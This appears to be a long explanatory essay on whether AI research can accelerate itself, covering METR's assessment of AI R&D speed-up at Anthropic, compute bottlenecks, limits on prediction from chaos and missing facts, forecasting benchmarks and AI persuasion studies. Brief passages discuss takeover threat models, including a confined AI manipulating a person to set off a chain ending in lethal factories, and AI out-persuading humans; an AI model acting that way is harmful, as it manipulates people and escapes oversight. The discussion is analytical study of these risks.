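Marcus's calculation of the scenario's probability is less convincing. He supposed that the scenario needs eight independent conditions, each with a 5% chance, which gives about 4 in 100 billion. But the conditions are not independent, since an AI that had solved the reliability problem would make most of the later steps more likely. If each condition had a 90% chance once the earlier ones had been met, the probability would be 43%. His calculation also covers the whole scenario, including AI taking over the world, and much of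 the loop could happen without a takeover.

The AI Futures Project has since replaced the scenario's forecasting method with a more explicit one. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts when AI will reach certain milestones, including the automated coder, which does all of a company's programming, and superintelligence, which is much better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks. At its release in December 2025, its forecast date for full automation of coding was three to five years later than the earlier model's. Much of the change came from a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it fully automates coding.

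The model treats programming and "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run, as separate abilities. Once AI has automated both, its superhuman research taste drives a second phase of acceleration. An automated coder can still make mistakes, as long as it doesn't need a human programmer to deal with them.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticizes the AI Futures Model for its sensitivity to one parameter. The parameter sets whether the time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete, grows faster than exponentially. Changing it can move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, considers time horizons too poorly defined to settle the parameter's value.

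The forecasters don't fully trust their model. With the inputs that Eli Lifland, one of its makers, considers most plausible, the median run takes five years to get from the automated coder to superintelligence. Lifland's own median estimate, which allows for what the model leaves out, is two years, and Kokotajlo's is a year and a half.

By November 2026, the scenario's forecasts had moved back towards the original date. Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026) reports that they now put AI beating top human experts between September 2027 and September 2028. The main reason is a measurement METR made inside Anthropic. Before that, most of the argument was about chips.

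### Do AI researchers run out of chips?

Researchers test an idea about AI by training models with it, which takes a lot of compute. Epoch AI estimated that 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs and 90% to experiments. If a million AI researchers had to share the chips that a few thousand people use today, most would spend their time waiting for compute.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and experiments. If the elasticity is below 1, a fixed number of chips limits the research effort, however many AI researchers there are. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate it from changes in the relative prices of researchers and chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu co-authored, calls the findings inconclusive.

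AI researchers might avoid the shortage by testing their ideas on small models. However, another group, Gundlach and colleagues, found that algorithms have improved faster for the largest models than for small ones, by about 2.5 times a year against 1.5. Some improvements seem to pay off only at large scale. The paper's appendix illustrates this with an extreme formula,

C = min(A, T) · T,

where C is the AI's capability, A the quality of its algorithms and T the compute used for training. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising A from 10 to 1,000 then adds nothing until the company gets more chips. An AI that designed brilliant algorithms would have to wait for hardware to run them on.

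The appendix also gives a good reply, which is that researchers looked for methods suited to larger computers because their companies were buying more chips every year. With a fixed supply of chips, they would have looked for methods suited to small computers, and might have found them. The historical record can't settle this, because the supply was never fixed for long enough.

### How strong is the loop now?

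Cunningham, an economist at METR, and his co-authors also tried to measure the loop. They express its strength as the product of three numbers: the return to research, the extra research that a more capable AI makes possible, and the extra capability that more efficient software brings. If the product is above 1, progress accelerates even if the company adds no staff or chips.

They set the return to research at 1, because the efficiency of AI software and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. They put the third number at 6.5, which means that tripling software efficiency adds about seven points to the index. The product then exceeds 1 if a one-point rise makes research at least 15% more productive (1 divided by 6.5 is about 0.15). One point is the difference between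 Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

The gain so far has been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made programmers any faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold increase in their productivity. Cunningham and colleagues think that figure is very likely too high, but even if it were correct, the gain would be only 9% a point. A gain of 15% a point would have made the staff more than nine times as productive.

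The conclusion is less certain than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. The paper lists another estimate, in which the efficiency of AI software grows tenfold a year. If that is right and the other inputs stay the same, the return to research is about 2 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the reported gains. The gains may also grow, since each generation of AI has so far helped researchers more than the last.

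The most direct measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's data, including test scores of unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate is that the pace doubled, though it considers anything from 1.3 to 3 times possible. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to the company's use of its own AI.

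Anthropic had set itself a threshold close to this figure. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes it as the point where AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. Anthropic plans to have stronger security and monitoring in place by then. In August 2026 the company reported that its models had not reached the threshold. In a second document, published in November, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not write the assessment, as concluding that Anthropic had passed its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

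The loop can double the pace of progress without being able to sustain itself. If its strength is one half, a 10% improvement in AI leads to extra research that brings another 5%, which brings another 2.5%, and so on. The total approaches 20%, so the loop doubles the pace of progress and then stops accelerating it. A strength of 0.6 (9% against a threshold of 15%) would eventually make progress 2.5 times as fast. METR's whole range of 1.3 to 3 times is compatible with a loop strength between about 0.2 and 0.7.

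The two studies therefore agree better than they seem to. But the multiplier grows quickly as the strength approaches 1, from 5 at a strength of 0.8 to 10 at 0.9, with no limit at 1. A modest further increase in strength could have a much larger effect than all the increases so far, which is a reason to take the forecasts for 2027 and 2028 seriously even though the present numbers don't imply them.

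### How far to trust the doubling

Outsiders can't check most of METR's evidence, because Anthropic redacted the majority of what the evaluators found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that publishing the causes of the speed-up could give other developers a roadmap for going faster. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own.

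Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. The index covers tasks with answers that are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on messier work. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that progress may have been unusually slow in the years METR used for comparison. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

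Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures. In informal polls, they said the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. METR (2026) had already criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and wording, and because people find it hard to judge their own productivity gains.

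Even if the twelvefold gain is accurate, the company's overall pace may only have doubled. If the work that AI speeds up used to take 55% of the time, and the rest, such as waiting for experiments, takes as long as before, the total time falls by about half. The amount of code engineers produce may also overstate the gain in pace. Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. One commenter on a post by Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher writing for himself, described a similar change at work and said that writing code faster lets a team test more product ideas, but the team finds good ones about as often as before.

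OpenAI's figures suggest that an AI can fail often and still be useful. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) summarizes a company report of 18 November. Between March and October, the agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. OpenAI warns that part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate.

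Even in October the agents failed at nearly two thirds of the longer tasks. But OpenAI's researchers ran so many agents that each researcher had the equivalent of 5.7 working days of agent labour every calendar day, eleven times as much as in May. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest model to help from a mid-career engineer using a 2024 model. A company can tolerate a high failure rate if attempts are cheap and somebody can quickly pick out the good results.

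Working on their own, the agents handled 79% of assignments to monitor a training run, but only 25% of those to write code for the systems that run finished models. Most of the ideas still come from people. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the researchers responsible for the main stage of training attributed every central idea to a person. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's programming assistant, Codex. One researcher's idea started to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Other researchers complained that the agents lack research taste and produce "AI slop" that needs close review.

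Results from outside studies are more mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2025), who found that AI-generated ideas for AI research are rated highly compared with human ones. They also cite Trehan and Chopra (2026), who found that four attempts at autonomous research showed a range of weaknesses in both execution and taste.

The policy institute RAND examined the whole industry in October. Its report, *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), states that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor. The *Technical primer* that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published on 30 November reports that AI systems now propose and test their own ideas in some projects, while people set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

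If humans still do the choosing and judging, those steps will limit progress, and the loop will weaken as everything else gets faster. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. In their example, a model needs two processes and AI improves only one, so progress stalls once the other becomes the bottleneck. Some processes also have little room for improvement. Code that uses a chip at 50% efficiency can become at most twice as efficient. The researchers expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as in making a finished model run faster, and less with new model architectures, where a proper test may require a large training run.

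### From better AI to everything else

Epoch AI quotes Cotra's description of what comes next if the first step succeeds. She expects a vast population of superhuman AI agents to invent things radically faster than people could. Within a year or two, they would probably have developed "truly sci-fi technologies like near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology".

This is close to Drexler's genie machine. Cotra gives the agents a year or two and a whole civilisation of their own, so they can run experiments and make mistakes. Her claim assumes only that labour is the main bottleneck. Epoch complains that hardly anyone checks this assumption for a particular technology. A nuclear weapon is much harder to develop than an axe, and a Dyson sphere, a structure that would capture most of the sun's energy, is presumably much harder than either. Forecasters have thought a lot about how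 good AI will become but very little about how difficult these projects are.

Forecasts of economic growth don't establish which technologies AI could make possible. Even if somebody knew that AI would multiply world output by a hundred, they still wouldn't know whether people could upload their brains or whether an AI could make a weapon that could defeat every army.

Epoch proposes a three-step procedure. A researcher first picks one technology and defines it concretely. She then states her assumptions about how many AI workers there are, how fast they think, how much compute each needs and what machinery they can operate. Finally, she estimates how long these workers would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need. She can repeat the estimate with other assumptions, such as workers that think a hundred times faster.

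The definition alone can change a forecast. A "near-light-speed spacecraft" might be a probe weighing a few grams or a ship with a crew. A crewed ship accelerating at a comfortable rate takes about a year to reach 70% of the speed of light, so the first full test flight would use up half or all of Cotra's period, and any faults it revealed would still need fixing.

Engineers have worked this way before, though without assumptions about AI. Epoch calls the method exploratory engineering. In 1903, 41 years before the first rocket reached space, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuels could drive a rocket fast enough for space travel and that gunpowder could not. Arthur C. Clarke described communication by satellite about 19 years early. Epoch admits that it picked successful examples and that a list of failures might look much worse. The method can also show only that a technology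 is feasible. Tsiolkovsky's equation was correct, but he couldn't use it to predict when a rocket would reach space.

### A solar panel that pays for the next one

Epoch knows of only one public example that combines exploratory engineering with explicit assumptions about AI. Damon Binder asked how fast energy production could grow once AI can do all human work. He designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour and asked how quickly it could produce enough to build a second one. He found that capacity could double on the scale of weeks.

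If it doubled every four weeks, it would grow about 8,000-fold in a year, but only about 90-fold if it doubled every eight weeks. Anything Binder's minimal design left out, such as a scarce material or a part that wears out early, could easily make the doubling time twice as long and so reduce the year's growth by a factor of about 90.

The fast rate also can't last. The world now uses about 20 terawatts of power. Thirteen doublings would bring that to about 160,000 terawatts, nearly all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Physical limits and competing demands for land would slow the expansion well before then.

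Still, Binder's estimate is more useful than a general claim that superintelligence would quickly transform the energy supply, because a critic can dispute the weight of the panels or the speed of the robots and recalculate. It also shows which idealisations the result needs. Large numbers of robots must already exist and be able to mine, manufacture and install with almost no human help, but the AI doesn't have to be infallible or discover new physics.

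### Can a datacentre practise?

Tom Reed disputes the second step for a different reason. In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), he doubts that AI that has automated its own research would be good at designing anything else. He argues that skill needs practice on real problems and that a datacentre contains very few of them. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people target it. An AI that improved itself in isolation would keep getting better at its benchmarks, and its makers might mistake this for superintelligence.

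Reed starts from the fact that current systems are better at some tasks than others, which he thinks reflects what they have been able to practise. Specialist firms build training environments for AI companies, and one firm says an engineer spends about a week on each environment to fix a single observed weakness. Reed argues that if practice in one area made models better at everything, companies would not need to buy skills one at a time.

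Programming is a special case because the internet holds an enormous number of actual programs, while for most other work it holds only descriptions and advice. An AI can read every biography of a president, but none of them records the thousands of decisions involved in becoming president. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary without showing it any games.

Reed considers three replies, one of which is that future AI will learn from far fewer examples, as people do. He answers that even a vast improvement in learning efficiency doesn't help if there are no relevant examples. He also cites arguments that much of the apparent progress in efficiency came from better data.

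But the number is rarely zero. An engineer who joins a rocket company has never worked on its rocket, but she manages because what she learned from physics and earlier projects carries over. The market for custom training environments is decent evidence that not much has carried over for AIs so far, though companies might also buy these environments just because a week of an engineer's time is cheap.

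Another reply is that AI could practise in simulations. Reed objects that the AI would have to judge its own success at tasks it doesn't yet understand. Even in programming, automatic graders misjudge success. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, the people who maintain the software would reject almost half of the solutions that the grader accepts. Reed also argues, in the spirit of the economist Friedrich Hayek, that whether a product is good depends on what millions of customers choose. A simulator can't contain that information, however intelligent its maker, because it doesn't exist until the customers choose.

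This argument is strong for markets and politics but weaker for engineering. In Reed's own example, a simulation can't reveal which of several drones would help Ukraine's army most. But it can show fairly well whether a drone will fly, because the laws of airflow don't depend on anyone's preferences. Most of the technologies in Cotra's claim pose this second kind of question. They raise the separate problem of how far calculation can replace physical experiments, which has little to do with customers' tastes.

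The last reply Reed considers is that, with continual learning, the AI wouldn't have to know everything before it left the datacentre, because it could learn extremely fast afterwards. He doubts that AI researchers could perfect a learning method without a wide range of real problems to test it on. Cunningham and colleagues are more open to the idea. Their model separates narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which affect the economy, and they think the narrow ones are more likely to accelerate first. But they also describe how an AI optimising for benchmarks might happen to find an algorithm that learns from very few examples while in use, which would quickly turn narrow progress into broad progress.

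Reed concludes that superintelligence outside programming will come from deploying AI throughout the economy, which he expects to be laborious and expensive. He considers it possible, and doubts that the world will look remotely normal in fifty years. It is hard to say how much delay this adds. A surgeon learns only from the operations she performs or watches, but a company could train one model on the experience of a million copies. Even if learning through deployment is slow, it could take much less time than a human career.

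Epoch responds to the more general objection that people can't predict what a superintelligence would do, just as a beginner at chess can't predict a grandmaster's moves. It suggests that forecasters instead imagine a billion AIs that each match the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. If these could build molecular nanotechnology within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. Forecasters can make this estimate without modeling a mind greater than their own. But it is only a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, because something smarter might succeed at a project that defeats a billion experts.

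The floor assumes the skill that Reed says a datacentre can't supply. Experts gained that skill by practising, often with physical equipment. Epoch's procedure can account for this, since its second step requires the forecaster to state what the AIs can do and which machines they control. She could make the estimate twice, once for AIs with their own laboratories and once for AIs with only their chips. The difference would show how much the forecast depends on access to the physical world.

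## Which questions could no AI answer by thought alone?

Even an AI of unlimited intelligence couldn't answer some questions by thought alone. A few have no general method of solution, and others need more computation than anyone could ever carry out. Many more depend on details too small to measure, or on facts that nobody has recorded or that don't exist yet. The mathematical limits are the most certain, but they rarely matter to a forecast, and the missing facts matter much more.

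### Proofs of impossibility

In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing proved that no computer program can solve the halting problem, which is to work out, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose somebody has written a program that can do this, called Judge. They could then write a second program, Contrary, which runs Judge on Contrary's own code. Contrary runs forever if Judge's answer is "stops", and stops if the answer is "runs forever". Judge is wrong either way, so no such program can exist.

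An AI on a computer is also a program, so the theorem applies to it however clever it is. So the oracle model, taken literally, is impossible. But Turing ruled out only a method that works for every program. Programmers can see that most of their own programs stop, and an AI could settle many harder cases. Engineers who need certainty, for instance in aircraft controls, can write code in a restricted style that makes it easy to prove that the program stops.

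Other questions have answers that a computer would certainly find eventually, but the search could take far too long. Suppose a spy wants to read a message that only one of about 10^77 possible keys can unlock, which is typical of strong modern encryption. A computer that tried a billion billion keys a second would need more than 10^51 years, and the universe is only about 10^10 years old. Intelligence would help only by finding a shortcut, and without one the spy would do better to steal the key. Nobody has found a good enough shortcut for the best ciphers, though nobody has proved that none exists.

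A huge number of possibilities can also make a problem look harder than it is. A salesman planning a round trip through 60 towns has nearly 10^80 routes to choose from, about as many as there are atoms in the observable universe. Yet in 2006 mathematicians found the shortest route through 85,900 points on a computer chip, and proved it was the shortest, using methods that rule out vast numbers of routes at once. The difficulty of a problem's worst cases is a poor guide to the difficulty of the cases people need to solve.

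### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Chaos, the exponential growth of small errors, is a more practical limit. Heninger (2023), a researcher at AI Impacts, calculated how quickly it ruins forecasts of a simplified pinball game.

Three disks of radius 2 cm stand in a triangle on a flat, frictionless board, with gaps of 5 cm between them. A player wants to keep a ball bouncing between the disks for as long as possible. The ball's path follows from simple geometry, so there are no unknown rules.

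Now imagine two balls on parallel paths a tiny distance apart. They hit the curved edge of a disk at slightly different points, where it faces in slightly different directions, so they bounce off at an angle to each other. If the paths were a distance d apart and the disk has radius R, the surface turns by at least d/R between the two points, and reflection doubles that angle. After crossing a gap of length L, the balls are at least

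(2L/R) · d

apart. With these measurements, 2L/R is 5, so the uncertainty grows at least fivefold with every bounce, and by 5^N over N bounces.

An atom is about a ten-billionth of a metre wide. Twelve bounces multiply that width by 5^12, or about 240 million, to give 2.4 cm. That is more than a disk's radius, so if one ball hits the next disk in the centre, the other misses it completely.

Better measurement helps little. A player who knows the ball's position to a tenth of a millimetre loses track of it after four bounces. With a camera a thousand times as precise, she loses track after eight. Another thousandfold improvement, to the width of an atom, gets her to twelve. The return is logarithmic, because multiplying the precision by a given factor only adds a fixed number of bounces. To double the forecast to 24 bounces, she would need another 240 million times the precision, down to distances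 thousands of times smaller than a proton.

Heninger argues that quantum mechanics rules out knowing the ball's position more precisely than an atom's width. That limit is too strict for a ball that weighs about 80 grams. By a rough calculation, the uncertainty principle would allow about ten million times more precision, but that would let us predict only ten more bounces, so his mistake makes little difference to the result.

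Weather is the classic natural example. According to *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), simulations of the atmosphere become useless after about ten days, when historical averages for the same place give better predictions. Short-range forecasts have improved steadily, and Heninger and Johnson guess that this took exponentially more computing power.

### Steering instead of predicting

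Most critics of the pinball argument accept its mathematics but deny that it limits what an AI could achieve. They argue that someone can usually get a desired result without predicting everything that happens on the way.

Professional pinball players are their best example. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion *You can't predict a game of pinball* quotes the claim that professionals can keep a ball in play for days. Heninger himself explains that they catch the ball on a flipper, then shoot it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers, so it spends little time among the disks. An AI could choose its plans in the same way. In another discussion, *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, a commenter suggests asking an oracle for plans that don't depend on unpredictable events. For example, a farmer who can't find out in March whether August will be dry can dig a reservoir.

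Feedback also reduces the need for foresight. In general, the faster a controller can react, the less accurate its predictions need to be. A machine that could nudge the pinball after every bounce would need to know the ball's position only to within about 4 mm, since the error would grow fivefold, to 2 cm, before the next nudge. Without the nudges, it would need atomic precision to predict the ball's path through twelve bounces. The pinball commenter gives the example of tokamaks, the doughnut-shaped reactors used in fusion research. The hot gas inside them is extremely chaotic and would escape within milliseconds, but fast and fairly simple control systems hold it in place.

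The third reply is that predicting statistics is often enough. Nobody can forecast the temperature in Paris on a particular day in 2040, but an insurer only needs to know how often heatwaves occur. Heninger and Johnson agree that the statistics of simple chaotic systems are predictable and that a superintelligence might predict them better than people do. They add that in some systems the odds shift unpredictably or depend on tiny details of how the system started.

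Steering requires the controller to stay in contact with the system. A commenter in the second discussion notes that a chaotic system stops doing what its controller wants soon after the connection breaks. Other people may also be steering, and if they react faster, they can cancel the effect of a much cleverer plan. The replies therefore apply more to an AI that acts than to one that only answers questions. An oracle can recommend digging a reservoir, but somebody on the farm has to watch the water level.

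Chaos still gives forecasters a reason to reject one type of story, in which an AI foresees a long chain of exact events. In an example from AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), a confined AI makes a remark that slightly changes someone's tone of voice in her next conversation, which sets off a series of events that ends with factories able to kill everyone. Chaos would make the AI's predictions fail somewhere along that chain, but it would not stop an AI that revised its plan every day, as generals and companies do. AI Impacts acknowledges that few people's worries about AI depend on it predicting such a chain.

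Even where chaos limits prediction, a better predictor can still win a contest. A machine that can predict eight bounces ahead is far from omniscient, but it would have a large advantage over a person who can predict three.

### Facts that nobody has

The United States flew no U-2 spy planes over Cuba for 38 days in the weeks before the missile crisis of 1962. Brenner (2026) recounts in *Myth of the AI Oracle* that CIA analysts, without photographs, wrongly concluded that the Soviet Union had put no offensive missiles there, since it had never done anything like that before. Brenner, a former head of American counterintelligence policy, thinks an AI trained on the past would tend to make the same mistake.

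Without photographs of the missiles, even a more intelligent analyst could not have confirmed that they were there. Such an analyst might still have helped by giving the missiles a higher probability and pressing harder for a flight to photograph them.

Brenner adds that people react to forecasts about themselves. Carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the rain, but governments and companies respond to each other's moves. If a trusted AI announced that a bank would fail on Friday, its customers would withdraw all their money on Thursday.

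The legal scholar Cass Sunstein turns this kind of objection into a general argument about AI and planning in a working paper, which The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* summarizes. Friedrich Hayek, the best-known critic of central planning, argued in a 1964 essay that in a complex enough system, nobody can explain why events happened as they did or predict what will happen next. Sunstein argues that an AI would lack the same information that officials lacked when they tried to plan economies, in reply to some people who now think AI could succeed.

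Sunstein's main evidence is a competition in which 160 teams used machine learning to predict what would happen to families with unmarried parents over the following year. The teams had years of unusually rich data, but their models did "only slightly better" than chance. His other example is whether two people will fall in love, which may depend on their childhoods, their brain chemistry and that morning's weather.

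The competition's 160 teams used much weaker models than today's, so a new attempt might do better. But if the data had held a strong signal, at least one team would probably have found it. That suggests the teams lacked information about the families, not skill in analysing it.

Sunstein's claim that AI can't predict a coin flip is less convincing. The pinball commenter observes that a robot with a high-speed camera can predict it by watching the coin spin. The flip is unpredictable only without the camera, so better sensors will remove some of today's limits. Sunstein concedes that an AI that knew "everything about everything" might predict even the most complex events, and that AI could give accurate probabilities, sometimes better than people's. But he doubts that the probabilities for a single life or a culture will ever get close to 0 or 100%.

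Some facts, such as the future customer choices that Reed stressed, can't be observed yet because they don't exist. A company can sell a trial version of a new phone in one city and find out within a month what people think of it. An AI might design a trial that gives a clear answer from far fewer customers. So a forecast can assume that AI will need fewer observations, but not that it will need none.

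### Does intelligence have an optimum?

François Chollet, an AI researcher known for his work on measuring machine intelligence, has suggested that extra intelligence may soon bring little benefit. In March 2026 posts quoted on the economist Noah Smith's blog, Noahpinion, he wrote that people imagine a future AI with an IQ of 10,000, as if intelligence were like height. He considers it a conversion ratio with a best possible value, so raising it is like "making the ball rounder". Once the ball is nearly a perfect sphere, further improvement is marginal. He thinks individual people are not quite there yet. Machines also have more speed and better memory, but he argues that people can mostly get these from their tools.

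For example, if a bent coin lands heads in 60 of 100 tosses, the best estimate of its chance of heads is 60%, give or take about ten percentage points. No statistician, human or AI, can get a much narrower range from those results alone. Ten thousand tosses would reduce the margin to about one point.

But a clever statistician would also measure how the coin is bent and film it in the air, rather than rely on the tosses alone. There may be a best possible conclusion from given data, but choosing which data to collect also takes intelligence. Towell, in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, agrees with Chollet that intelligence isn't a single quantity like height, but calls Chollet's overall claim "mostly wrong".

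The existence of an optimum also doesn't show that people are near it. AI Impacts compares three games. Almost any child can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a superintelligence could do no better. In pinball, nobody can plan more than a few bounces ahead. In chess, nobody knew how much room for improvement there was until computers overtook people. Players might once have thought their champions were close to perfect, but computers have been better than the best of them since 1997.

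Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman used Swedish data to look for the point where extra intelligence stops helping. According to AI Impacts, the data show that doctors, lawyers and economists have higher cognitive abilities than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. Barak and Edelman concluded that intelligence matters more for short-term work than for long-term goals, where nobody can predict much in detail. They think a superintelligent chief executive might have no advantage over a person with AI advisers. AI Impacts points out that leadership jobs may also require charisma, and that a trade-off between charisma and intelligence would produce the same pattern. It thinks the argument shows that a superintelligence's advantage may be smaller than people expect, but not that it is close to zero.

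Smith proposed an idea similar to Chollet's a year earlier and takes it seriously, but he still expects AI to transform the economy. One reason, familiar from the growth models, is that companies can build more machines but not more people. Another is that AI could collect knowledge that nobody has written down. The German company Zeiss makes the world's best mirrors for chip-making machines, but no single employee knows how, because the skill consists of many small tricks spread across the workforce. Cameras and sensors could record what the employees do, and an AI could look for patterns.

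His third reason is a more direct challenge to Chollet. Smith suspects that nature contains "cloud laws", regularities that a machine can use but that are too complicated for any person to grasp or explain. Human language seems to follow such laws, since linguists never reduced it to simple rules and language models learned it anyway. People can't find a cloud law by working together, because each person has to explain her part to the others. Nobody knows how many such laws exist, but protein folding may be another case, because AlphaFold predicts shapes without a rule that a biologist could memorize.

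### Are people already near the limit in forecasting?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a testable version of this claim in 2025. In a passage that Noahpinion quotes, they argue that few real-world tasks are like chess, and that many have a high "irreducible error", meaning mistakes that chance makes unavoidable, with people already performing close to that limit. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

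ForecastBench tests the first prediction. This benchmark compares AI systems' probability estimates for future events with those of superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. Half of the questions come from databases of figures such as stock prices. The other half come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and for these, forecasters see the market's probability from ten days before their answers are due.

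Leaving aside an adjustment for difficulty, a forecaster scores 70 if she gives a 70% probability to the actual outcome of every question. Always answering 50% scores 50, and an oracle would score 100. In the pseudonymous analysis *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated what the scores on market questions meant in August.

| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| Ordinary language models that don't see the market's probability | 51.5 |
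| The same models when they see it | 68.1 |
| Anyone who copies the probability they see | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Best AI system (Cassi) | 76.6 |

The AI leads by one point. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) compared the same system with superforecasters and found the data consistent with equal accuracy (p = 0.41). In early results on the database questions, 17 AI entries ranked above the superforecasters, but the institute, which runs the benchmark, describes the overall result as parity.

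Even parity is open to dispute. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that the superforecasters answered only once, in July 2024, and mostly worked alone, although research shows that they do better in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but its objection is fair, and the institute also warns that its comparison gets less reliable with time. Good Judgment suspects, too, that the AI systems copied the market, since one older model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. Dominus tested 527 entries and found that 442 did significantly worse than the market price. None was demonstrably better after he corrected for the number of tests, although Cassi and the superforecasters, who had also seen the prices, came closest.

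Live contests avoid the problem of old human forecasts. In February, Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform, projected that AI might overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027. From January to April, it ran a tournament that compared a team of the best bots with a team of ten professionals on 99 questions. Zero meant a draw, and a negative score meant the professionals won. The bots scored −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, compared with −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. The professionals were still stronger individually, with nine of the ten beating every bot.

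On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that hundreds of entrants took part, and that AIs also came second and fifth. One developer of a forecasting AI turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on a prediction market, which is hard to do by copying the market's prices. However, newspapers rarely write about developers who lost money, so this success may owe something to luck.

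Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the forecasting company Preseen, compares such tournament wins to "exhibition results" and does not accept them as proof of equality. It attributes the improvement to diligence. In half an hour, an AI can do research that would take the author a week, and for one question Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. If diligence alone can improve a forecast, human forecasters were not using all the available information, and some of their error was reducible.

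Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far, because the best AI systems forecast about as well as the best people, and not clearly better. But the bots closed nearly the whole gap in about a year, and nothing in the results suggests that they have reached a ceiling. It was also possible to do much better than ordinary forecasters. A 2015 study reported by Hindustan Times found that superforecasters judged events 300 days away as reliably as regular forecasters judged events 60 days away. If AI is still level with the superforecasters in two years, despite large gains elsewhere, the claim about irreducible error will look much stronger.

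The tournaments also leave out the questions that planners most need answered, such as what would happen to crime if a government cut police funding, compared with if it didn't. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, reports that AI equals or beats the best people on standard questions, but that about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional ones. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute think AI is still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions.

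Even an excellent AI forecaster falls far short of the oracle model, because it gives a probability where an oracle would answer yes or no. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger asked one whether Americans would catch half as many colds and other respiratory infections by 2040. After five minutes of research, it gave a probability of 7%, citing among other reasons the 200 or more viruses that cause colds.

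### Persuasion

AI Impacts suggested in 2023 that there might be a fairly low limit on how persuasive even a superintelligence could be. It argues that chaos would prevent an AI from manipulating someone by simulating their brain, trying thousands of messages on the simulation and sending the one that worked. Where the brain behaves chaotically, even the most accurate copy physically possible would stop matching the original in less than a second. AI Impacts had not yet compared this theory with evidence, such as how well the most skilled human manipulators do.

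Better evidence comes from a June 2026 preprint by researchers at AISI and Oxford, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues). It found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. These professionals were evidently far from the limit of persuasion. The AI also didn't need a simulated brain, because a speaker can adjust to the listener's responses during a conversation, much like a machine that nudges the pinball after each bounce.

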